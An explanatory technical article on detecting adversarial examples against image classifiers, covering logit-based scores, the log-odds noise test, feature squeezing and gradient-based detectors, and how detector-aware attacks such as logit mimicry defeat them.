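# Detecting Adversarial Examples from Logits, Gradients and Saliency Maps: How the Detectors Work and Where They Fail

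## What a detector of adversarial examples has to do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Usually the input is an image, and the attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a network that labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "truck". The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that examples built against one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training data. The problem extends beyond images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that a malware classifier is useless if an attacker can slightly edit a malicious file so that it passes as harmless but is still malicious.

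A developer can try to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly, or leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a second procedure that rejects suspicious inputs. Researchers turned to detection because early attempts to make classifiers robust mostly failed, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Detection looks easier because rejecting an input doesn't require finding its correct label. But a useful detector must also let ordinary inputs through and keep working when the attacker switches methods or learns about the detector.

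### The classifier and its gradients

A simple neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs (the activations) by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and usually sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

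A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give an image the logits (5, 2, 1). The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the classifier predicts "cat". Adding 10 to every logit would not change these probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 10 would keep the same prediction but raise the probability of "cat" to within about 10⁻¹³ of 1.

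Many detectors use gradients, which measure how much one number in this calculation would change if another changed slightly. The loss is a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The input gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each pixel value moved slightly. The parameter gradient does the same for the network's weights. Training uses it to adjust the weights, but a detector can compute it for a finished network without changing them. The detector *GraN* (2020) measures the size of this gradient layer by layer. A detector in use doesn't have the correct label, so *GraN* computes the loss from the input and the network's own output.

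A saliency map gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, define it as the absolute value of the derivative of one class's logit with respect to each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. They used the logit rather than the class's probability because the probability can also rise when the other classes' logits fall. There are many other ways to compute such scores, which are generally called attributions.

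### What counts as an adversarial example

Formally, suppose a classifier correctly labels an input x as y. A second input x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y, if x′ is a valid input (with pixel values between 0 and 1, say), and if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier should give.

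The budget is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it limits. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in L∞. This lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image at once, each by up to about 3% of its range. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

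This definition excludes altered images that the network still classifies correctly and clean photographs that it misclassifies. Some detectors are nevertheless designed for or trained on a wider range of errors. *GraN* is meant to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *AdvCheck* (2023), which uses the gradient at one chosen layer, is trained on images with random noise added until the classifier fails, on the assumption that random noise will cover many kinds of attack. That may be a sensible design, but tests on natural errors and tests on attacks measure different things.

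### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain that the attack works because many small changes add up. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, the attack can shift its value by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.05, the shift is about 4.8, which is more than the gap of 3 between "cat" and "dog" in the example above. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.1, one of their networks misclassified 87% of the attacked images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. A detector therefore can't rely on low confidence to tell whether someone has tampered with an image.

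Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image, which for L∞ means clipping each value. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would reach a much higher loss than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are usable.

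The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change instead of spending a fixed budget. For a target class t it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Z stands for the logits. If the target is "dog" and the logits are (5, 2, 1), the second term starts at 5 − 2 = 3, and the attack pushes it down to zero, where "dog" draws level, or further to −κ if the attacker wants a confident mistake. A binary search sets c, the balance between the two terms. In their 2016 paper Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The parameter κ matters a good deal for detection, since with it the attacker decides how confident the wrong answer will look.

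Square Attack uses only the class scores that the classifier returns, not its gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks, and repeats this with squares that get smaller over time. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019) designed it partly for networks whose gradients are misleading or close to zero, where PGD can fail even though adversarial examples exist.

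Such networks are not rare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy as a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. For logits (5, 2, 1), the weights are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but shrinks all three weights to around 10⁻¹³ or less, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant showed much more accurately how weak the model was.

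AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed configuration: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based attack called FAB, and an attack called Square. One of the PGD versions replaces the cross-entropy loss with a ratio of differences between logits. This ratio is −0.75 for both (5, 2, 1) and (50, 20, 10), so rescaling the logits does not change it. In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Its developers recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. But AutoAttack was made for classifiers, and its standard form has no term for evading a detector.

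### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a very simple detector, which rejects an image if the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image exceeds 2.45. The intended false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean inputs flagged, was 5%. In the test, the FPR was 6%, and the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of adversarial inputs flagged, was 96% for images attacked with PGD.

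Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives four clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial images the scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four adversarial images and wrongly flags one clean image, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the FPR to 0%, but it also lowers the TPR to 50%.

The AUC, or area under the curve of TPR against FPR, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. In the toy example, the adversarial image scores higher in 14 of the 16 such pairs, so the AUC is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC far below 50% means that adversarial inputs usually score as less suspicious than clean ones.

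A detector with a respectable AUC can still miss most adversarial examples at a low FPR. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check the classifier's answers. Against a PGD attack aimed at both networks, this detector reached an AUC of 79.1% on CIFAR-10 but caught only 21.5% of the adversarial images at an FPR of 1%. Performance at a low FPR matters because nearly all inputs are clean in most uses. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, an FPR of 5% produces about 500 false alarms and at most 10 correct detections.

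They also report a bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts, which was 57.2% in the same test. This equals one minus the TPR at the threshold in use, provided the TPR counts only attacks that fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy with detection also accounts for how often the attacker fools the classifier, which the bypass rate leaves out. It is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector.

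The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. If an attack changes the label on 80 of 100 images that the classifier normally gets right, and the detector accepts 20 of those 80, the bypass rate is 25% and robust accuracy with detection is 80%. If another attack changes the label on only 10 of the same 100 images and the detector accepts all 10, the bypass rate rises to 100%, but robust accuracy with detection also rises, to 90%. If a paper reports only one of these numbers, readers cannot work out the other from it.

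### What the attacker knows

Each of these rates describes a detector against a particular attacker. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and searches for inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and hope that the attack also works on the real detector.

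It is sensible to test against the zero-knowledge attacker first, because a detector that fails there has failed altogether. The perfect-knowledge attacker comes next, since a detector that withstands it should also withstand the limited-knowledge attacker. Testing against the limited-knowledge attacker is informative only when the detector passes the first test and fails the second.

The most important distinction is between detector-unaware attacks, which target only the classifier, and detector-aware (or adaptive) attacks, which target both the classifier and the detector. It is easily confused with the distinction between white-box attacks, where the attacker can see inside the classifier, and black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. PGD is a white-box attack and Square is a black-box one, but both are detector-unaware in their ordinary forms. A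 detector can therefore be tested on a wide range of white-box and black-box attacks without being tested on any detector-aware ones. For example, the gradient-size detector with the threshold of 2.45 flagged every image from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack but 22% of those from a version built to avoid it, although that version had to change the images more, with the median L2 change rising from 0.34 to 0.81.

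### The meaning of "layer-local"

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and two colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting adversarial examples from an inference provenance graph, a graph of the units active for one input, joined by the network's connections between layers. It describes existing detectors, by contrast, as relying on "layer-local" signals. The introduction gives logits, gradients and saliency maps as examples, and objects that such signals treat parts of the model in isolation. The abstract's examples are activations and attribution scores.

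Taken literally, the label is wrong for most of these. The logits come out of the last layer, but they also depend on the weights in every earlier layer. The input gradient involves even more of the network. Computing it takes a forward pass and then a backward pass through all the layers, and the result depends on the weights at each step and on which ReLU units were switched on. A saliency map of the kind Simonyan and colleagues define comes from the same backward pass.

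Parameter gradients show the difficulty most clearly, because they do belong to particular layers. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is the product of the layer's input activations and a backpropagated error signal. The activations depend on all the earlier layers, and the error signal depends on all the later ones. So when *GraN* takes the norm of the gradient at one layer, the result depends on the whole network, as does the gradient that *AdvCheck* uses at its chosen layer. Activations in an early layer come closest to being local, since later layers don't affect them, but they still depend on the layers before them.

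"Layer-local" makes sense as a description of where a detector reads its signal, not of what the signal depends on. The term is still useful because where a detector reads its signal limits what it can distinguish. Two images can produce the logits (5, 2, 1) through quite different activity inside the network, and a detector that uses only the logits must give them the same score. A gradient retains more information, but it multiplies the layers' contributions together, and a detector can't in general recover the individual contributions from the product.

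A layer-local detector reads its signal at one place in the network, or at several places that it treats separately. A cross-layer detector computes a score that depends on how activity in one layer relates to activity in another. The distinction is blurry in at least one common case, where a detector collects one number per layer and passes the list to a small trained classifier. If that classifier is flexible enough, it can learn that a high value at one layer is suspicious only when the value at another is low.

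## Detecting from the logits

A detector that reads only the logits uses numbers the classifier already computes, ten per image for CIFAR-10. The simplest detectors turn these numbers into a single score. Others use a second classifier trained on them, or compare the outputs for several versions of the same image.

### Confidence and energy

The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class. A detector based on it flags an input when this probability is too low. The energy score uses all the logits z₁, z₂, and so on:

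E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Clean images tend to have one large logit and therefore a very negative energy, so the detector flags an input when its energy is too high.

The clean cat image from the previous section, with logits (5, 2, 1), has an MSP of 0.936. Its exponentials sum to about 158.5, so its energy is −log(158.5), or about −5.07. If an attacker alters the image so that its logits become (1, 7, 2), the classifier labels it "dog". The exponentials then sum to about 1,106.7, the MSP rises to 0.991, and the energy falls to about −7.01. The attacked image looks more normal than the clean one on both scores, so any threshold that flags it also flags the clean image.

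The two scores fail together because they are closely related. The energy equals the logarithm of the MSP minus the largest logit, which for the clean image is −0.07 − 5. When the classifier is confident, the logarithm is close to zero, so the energy is approximately minus the largest logit. The scores are not equivalent, since adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the MSP unchanged. However, an attack that drives up the logit of the wrong class improves both scores.

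Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat MSP and energy as useful baselines because they need no extra feature extractor, but warn that both may miss confident errors. When they attacked each score directly, both did worse than their trained verifier. The scores work against an attack that stops as soon as the label changes. If the attacked logits are (3, 3.1, 1), the MSP is only 0.49 and the energy is −3.81, which both look suspicious compared with the clean image's scores. But the attacker decides where to stop. A developer could add a second threshold to flag unusually high confidence, which would catch careless attackers, but an attacker can avoid it by aiming for ordinary confidence.

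### Classifiers on logits, and feature squeezing

A single score discards most of the pattern in the logits. For example, clean photographs of dogs might usually have "cat" as the runner-up and "truck" far behind. The logits (1, 7, 2), which rank "truck" above "cat", would then be unusual even though the confidence is not. A developer can use such patterns by training a small classifier to distinguish the logits of clean images from those of attacked images.

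Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, built a detector of this kind for CIFAR-10. It is a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and it takes 20 inputs, which are the image's ten logits and each logit's average over noisy copies of the image. They trained it on only 800 images and validated it on another 200. A detector like this learns whatever separates clean logits from those of the attacks in its training set, so it may miss attacks that change the logits in other ways.

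Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, compares a classifier's outputs on an image and a simplified copy, made for example by rounding the colours to fewer levels or smoothing the image. It flags the input if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, and it needs no second classifier. The classifier should still label a photograph of a cat as a cat after mild simplification, but the simplification may remove the effect of an adversarial change.

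Suppose squeezing changes the clean image's logits from (5, 2, 1) to (4.5, 2, 1). The absolute differences between the class probabilities then sum to about 0.07. If squeezing changes the attacked image's logits from (1, 7, 2) to (4, 3, 1), the sum is about 1.46, and almost any sensible threshold separates the two images. But if the attack is strong enough that squeezing only changes the logits to (1, 6, 2), the sum is about 0.03, and the attacked image again looks more normal than the clean one.

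The published rates, quoted from the original work in *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 100% of images from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which looks for small changes, but only 55% of those from PGD in L∞, with an FPR below 5% in both cases. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, it caught 64% of PGD images at an FPR of 5%. Xu and colleagues suspected that the method works better on smaller perturbations. They tested it against detector-aware attacks only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that such attacks could evade it.

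### The log-odds noise test

Roth and colleagues also compare outputs for different versions of an image, but they add random noise instead of simplifying the image. They measure changes in the logits, where a change remains visible even if the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. For a predicted class y and any other class z, they define the log-odds as the logit of z minus the logit of y, which is negative because y has the largest logit.

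1. Add random noise to the image many times and run the classifier on each noisy copy.
2. For each class z other than y, subtract the original log-odds from the noisy log-odds. A positive result means that noise moved the classifier towards z.
3. Standardise the result by subtracting the mean change for clean training images of class y and dividing by its standard deviation. Each pair of classes has its own mean and standard deviation, because noise makes some pairs easier to confuse than others.
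4. Average over the noisy copies and compare the result with a threshold for that pair of classes. Flag the image if any class reaches its threshold.
5. If the image is flagged, guess that its true class is the one that exceeds its threshold by the most.

With the attacked logits (1, 7, 2), the predicted class is "dog". Suppose the average logits of the noisy copies are (3, 5, 2), and take some invented values for the means, standard deviations and thresholds:

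| | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Original log-odds against "dog" | −6 | −5 |
| Average log-odds under noise | −2 | −3 |
| Change | 4 | 2 |
| Mean change for clean dogs | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Standardised change | 4 | 2 |
| Threshold | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Amount above threshold | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The detector flags the image and correctly guesses "cat", although "dog" still has the highest average logit after noise. This matters because noise alone rarely restores the right answer. In measurements on CIFAR-10, adding noise to adversarial images raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but on average never enough to make it the top class.

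Roth and colleagues explain the drift towards the true class geometrically. An adversarial image is much closer to the photograph it came from than to any other image. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. They also found that the wrong label holds only in a narrow cone around the direction of the attack. The true class surrounds this cone, so a random step tends to lead back towards it. Adversarial images were farther on average from the nearest decision boundary than clean images were, with an L2 distance of 0.37 against 0.27, so the drift is not simply a result of being closer to a boundary.

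The test doesn't quite fit the earlier description of a layer-local detector, because it uses only the last layer's outputs but computes them at hundreds of points around the input. Two images with identical logits can therefore get different scores if their logits respond differently to noise. The running time grows in proportion to the number of noisy copies. The full version draws 256 copies for each type and strength of noise and takes a majority vote across them. Using only the best type and strength, with fewer copies, was about ten times faster and lost little accuracy.

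### What the test detected

Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of adversarial images with a wide residual network, at an FPR of 0.2%. With two smaller networks it caught 95.0% and 93.8%, at FPRs of 0.8% and 1.4%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% with each of five networks, at an FPR of at most 1.9%. Running PGD for up to 1,000 steps made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

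The guesses at the true class were also good. To improve them, Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the standardised changes for each predicted class. The wide network then labelled 92.7% of the PGD images correctly, compared with 2.6% without the defence, and its accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%.

The detection test is not entirely independent of the attack. They describe it as independent because it uses no adversarial images to compute the means and standard deviations. But they chose the thresholds to give the highest detection rate at a fixed FPR on a held-out set that included adversarial images, and ten classes require 90 thresholds. Still, the test carried over fairly well to attacks that the logistic regression was not trained on. With one of the smaller networks, it detected 96.1% of images from PGD in L2 at an FPR of 1.0%, and 91.6% from the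 Carlini-Wagner attack at an FPR of 4.8%.

Roth and colleagues also tried a detector-aware attack. Since the test relies on noise, they reasoned that an attacker would want an image that keeps its wrong label under noise, so they ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation. Detection fell to 71.4% on the wide network, at an FPR of 4.5%. An attack that followed gradients through the test itself was less effective. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

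### Why the first detector-aware attack was the wrong one

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show what this attack missed by splitting the statistic into two parts. Leaving aside the standardisation, the change in log-odds for "cat" against "dog" is

(cat's average lead over dog under noise) + (dog's lead over cat in the original image)

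For the attacked image above, this is −2 + 6 = 4. For a clean photograph of a dog with logits (2, 5, 1), whose noisy copies also put "cat" 2 behind "dog" on average, it is −2 + 3 = 1. The average gap after noise is the same for both images, so the attacked one is suspicious only because the classifier was more confident in it before the noise was added.

Ordinary PGD produces images with a large second part, because it keeps increasing the wrong class's lead. The Carlini-Wagner attack in its usual form stops just past the decision boundary, so the second part is small, but a little noise returns the image to its true class and makes the first part large. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part but doesn't limit the second. For an image with logits (0, 20, 1), dog's logit might still exceed cat's by 13 points under noise, yet the sum would be −13 + 20 = 7, higher than for the attacked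 image we started with.

An attacker therefore has to make the image as robust to noise as a clean one, and no more confident. Tramèr and colleagues did this by picking a clean image from another class and using PGD, within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, to minimise the squared distance between its logits and those of the attacked image. On CIFAR-10 this fooled the classifier every time. The test caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten, although the ten-source version needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image. When they averaged the same objective over noise, the test caught 0%, which is below its false positive rate.

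### Mimicking clean logits under noise

Hosseini and colleagues had independently found much the same attack. For each class, they averaged the logits of clean images that the classifier assigns to it and, separately, the logits of noisy copies of those images. Their logit mimicry attack changes an image so that its logits approach the target class's clean average and the logits of its noisy copies approach the noisy average. The loss is a weighted sum of the two distances, with a weight of 0.25 on the clean distance and 0.75 on the noisy one.

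They tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 56-layer residual network, using 50 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the true positive rates of the log-odds test and their small classifier at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixel values between −1 and 1. The baseline attack uses PGD to push the target's logit far above the others.

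| Detector | Baseline attack (1% / 5% FPR) | Baseline averaged over noise (1% / 5%) | Logit mimicry (1% / 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 96.6% / 99.9% | 3.6% / 48.8% | 0.3% / 2.2% |
| Small classifier on logits | 99.9% / 100% | 74.9% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 1.6% |

The small classifier beats the log-odds test on both of the simpler attacks, so it picks up patterns that the test doesn't use. It is no better against mimicry, where both detectors flag a smaller share of the mimicry images than of the clean ones.

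Other results from the same experiment support Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with noise of standard deviation 10. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so this noise pushes more than 90% of them to one extreme or the other and leaves almost nothing of the picture. The log-odds test still caught 96.9% of the baseline attack's images at an FPR of 1%. If the noisy logits contain almost no information about the image, most of the signal must come from the original logits, which the baseline attack was set to make very confident. At that noise level, the test therefore seems to detect mainly overconfidence.

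Roth and colleagues' test relied on the assumption that adversarial examples in general respond to noise differently from clean images, which turned out to be false. They had evidence that this holds for common attacks, and they say in their abstract that the test exploits anomalies that attacks introduce, particularly attacks that choose the best perturbation within a norm limit. But those anomalies result from what the attacks optimise. Neither PGD nor Carlini-Wagner optimises for ordinary-looking logits, and an attacker who wants them can optimise for them directly.

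Roth and colleagues had also argued that the logistic regression they added would be hard to attack because it is shallow and has few inputs, all of them random. However, an attacker can deal with the randomness by averaging. Having few inputs may help the attacker, who can adjust 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image and has to match only ten logits and their ten averages under noise.

### Retraining the detector

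To counter mimicry attacks, Hosseini and colleagues retrained the detector on mimicry examples. It then caught 62.7% of new mimicry images at an FPR of 5%, so the mimicry still left differences that a detector could learn. When they added the detector's loss to the attack, the TPR fell to 1.7%, and the attack still fooled the main network every time.

Next they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images, but only 2.9% of images from a new attack against it.

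Hosseini and colleagues tested one small detector design on one dataset, with a classifier that had no defence of its own. This is too little to support their conclusion that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the choice of classifier may matter. If it has been trained on adversarial examples, an attacker finds it hard to reproduce the logits of another class, so copying logits would probably not work. They leave open how well the noise test would do with such a classifier, and whether a better attack exists. For ordinary classifiers, the evidence against the noise test is strong, since two groups independently broke it with similar attacks.

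### Attackers who cannot see inside the network

Both of these attacks use gradients from the real classifier. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) studied whether the log-odds test still helps when the attacker doesn't have those gradients. Their attacker sends training images to the defended classifier, trains a substitute network on the labels that come back, and attacks the substitute instead. The detector indirectly makes this harder, because the attacker gets no usable label for a rejected image and, in these experiments, leaves it out of the substitute's training data.

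They measured the share of adversarial examples that the defence either labelled correctly or rejected, and subtracted the share that an undefended network labelled correctly. They gave attackers between 1% and 100% of the training data and generated the examples with the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. On CIFAR-10, the log-odds test raised the share by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Against the attacker with all the data, the share rose from 25.9% to 57.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average improvement was only 2.32 points.

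The test also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, far more than Roth and colleagues had reported. These losses make the gains look worse. Rejecting 23% of all CIFAR-10 inputs at random would lower clean accuracy by about as much and, by the same accounting, gain about 12 points against these attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, random rejection with the same loss of clean accuracy would gain about 16 points, much more than the test did.

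These figures may not measure the original method fairly. Mahmood and colleagues wrote their own implementation, used only one type of noise, and set the thresholds using PGD images with a much smaller budget than 8/255. The CIFAR-10 row in their table of clean accuracy is also implausible, because accuracy rises from 0.3% at an FPR of 1% to 99.3% at an FPR of 80%, when it should fall as the detector rejects more clean images.

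The 2021 journal version of *Beware the Black-Box* adds a comparison with an attacker who trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, querying raised the attack's success rate against the log-odds test by at least 20 points. It helped about as much against the undefended network, whose accuracy under attack was 35.1% without queries and 11.1% with them. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the substitute imitating the classifier better, rather than from the attacker learning to get around the detector.

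## Detecting from gradients

The log-odds test failed partly because an attacker can choose the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Gradient detectors rely instead on attackers' tendency to stop as soon as the label changes. This leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal. The loss is steep there, and a small further change can flip the label again. A detector can measure the steepness, or it can attack the image and see how soon the label changes.

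### How GraN works

Lust and Condurache's *GraN* measures steepness with respect to the network's weights:

1. Run the classifier on the input and record the predicted class.
2. Blur the input slightly, using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.4, and run the classifier again.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the blurred copy's output, treating the class predicted for the original input as the correct answer.
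4. Backpropagate this loss and, for each layer, add up the absolute values of the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. This sum is the gradient's L1 norm.
5. Pass the list of norms to a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability that the classifier is wrong.

The blur is meant to remove the adversarial change. If it succeeds, the model's output for the blurred copy no longer matches the original label, so the loss and its gradient grow. Lust and Condurache found that blurring helps but is not essential.

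They compared GraN with LID, a detector that measures where an input's activations lie relative to those of 100 stored training images. The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10. The BIM attack (basic iterative method) is nearly the same as PGD without the random start. The JSMA attack changes a few pixels at a time.

| Cause of the error | GraN | LID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| BIM-a (stops when the label changes) | 84.7% | 82.2% |
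| BIM-b (runs for a fixed number of steps) | 99.7% | 100% |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.2% | 81.7% |

GraN also won five of the seven comparisons on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but lost all seven on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its logistic regression has only 35 parameters, and GraN needed only 0.5% of LID's computing time. However, it needs the network's weights, and Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, point out that a customer who licenses a sealed model doesn't have them.

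Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each row of the table, using examples of the attack in that row, so the figures don't measure how well the method detects unseen attacks. BIM-a is also much harder to detect than BIM-b, which is odd if adversarial images stand out because they sit near the decision boundary, since BIM-a is the version that stops there. One possible explanation is that a detector trained on BIM-b can learn to treat unusually small gradients as a sign of an attack.

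### What the norm measures at the last layer

The last layer shows why a gradient might be unusually small. Let h be the activations entering this layer, so that the logits are z = Wh + b. Let p be the vector of class probabilities and e the vector with a 1 for the predicted class ŷ and 0 elsewhere. The loss is −log p_ŷ, and its derivative with respect to the logit zᵢ is pᵢ − eᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects zᵢ in proportion to hⱼ, so

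∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (pᵢ − eᵢ) hⱼ

Squaring these entries, adding them up and taking the square root gives

‖∇_W L‖₂ = ‖p − e‖₂ · ‖h‖₂

The first factor depends only on the logits. Here it is for the clean cat image and the two attacked versions from the previous section:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | ‖p − e‖₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 2, 1) | 0.081 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | (3, 3.1, 1) | 0.68 |
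| Attack that continues | (1, 7, 2) | 0.012 |

The first attack stands out clearly. The second has a factor about one-seventh of the clean image's, so its gradient is also smaller unless h is at least seven times as long. h is unlikely to grow that much while the logits stay the same, because a longer h usually means larger logits. If the constants b are zero, doubling h without changing its direction would double the logits to (2, 14, 4) and cut the first factor to about 0.00007, so the product would shrink.

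GraN uses the L1 norm, and the L1 norm of p − e is exactly 2(1 − p_ŷ), where p_ŷ is the maximum softmax probability. Without the blur, its last-layer feature is therefore 2(1 − p_ŷ) multiplied by a measure of the size of h. The gradients at earlier layers also depend on activations and weights, but they are still linear in p − e, so all the norms approach zero when the classifier is extremely confident. The logistic regression's weighted sum then approaches a constant, and clean and adversarial images get almost the same score.

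Blurring helps if it undoes the attack. Suppose it works as squeezing did in the earlier example, changing the attacked logits from (1, 7, 2) to (4, 3, 1) and the clean ones from (5, 2, 1) to (4.5, 2, 1). With the original labels, the first factor is then 1.02 for the attacked image and 0.13 for the clean one. If the blur only changes the attacked logits to (1, 6, 2), however, the attacked image's factor is 0.03, and it again looks safer than the clean image.

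Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, measured how often an attack makes the gradient longer, without any blurring. On two CIFAR-10 classes, the weight gradient was longer than the original image's for 93% of BIM-a images but only 2% of BIM-b images. They explain that BIM-b pushes images away from the boundary into regions where the loss is less sensitive to the weights. Their figures also show FGSM lengthening the gradient for just 21% of these images, and no attack lengthening it for more than half of the examples in an Android malware dataset, yet they treat BIM-b as the only exception.

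Detectors that use other gradients have also mostly been tested on images close to the decision boundary, which are easier to detect. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* tested its input-gradient detector only on attacks that stopped changing the image once the classifier got it wrong, so its high detection rates apply to images near the boundary. *AdvCheck* has a similar limitation because it makes training images by adding noise only until the label changes, which will tend to produce images just past a boundary, not confident mistakes.

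### Using the gradient's direction

Confidence affects a gradient's direction less than its length. Dhaliwal and Shintre compare the weight gradient for a new input with the gradients for a set of training images, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. A high value means a small change to the weights would affect the loss on both images similarly, which suggests that the network processes them in similar ways.

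On the two-class data, the highest cosine was lower for the attacked image than for the original in 64% (BIM-b) to 87% of cases, depending on the attack. A logistic regression on many cosines did far better than this single value, with AUCs of at least 99% on all three datasets against attackers who did not know about the detector. On attacks left out of training one at a time, the detector's accuracy was above 93% in every case except BIM-b on MNIST, where it was 78%.

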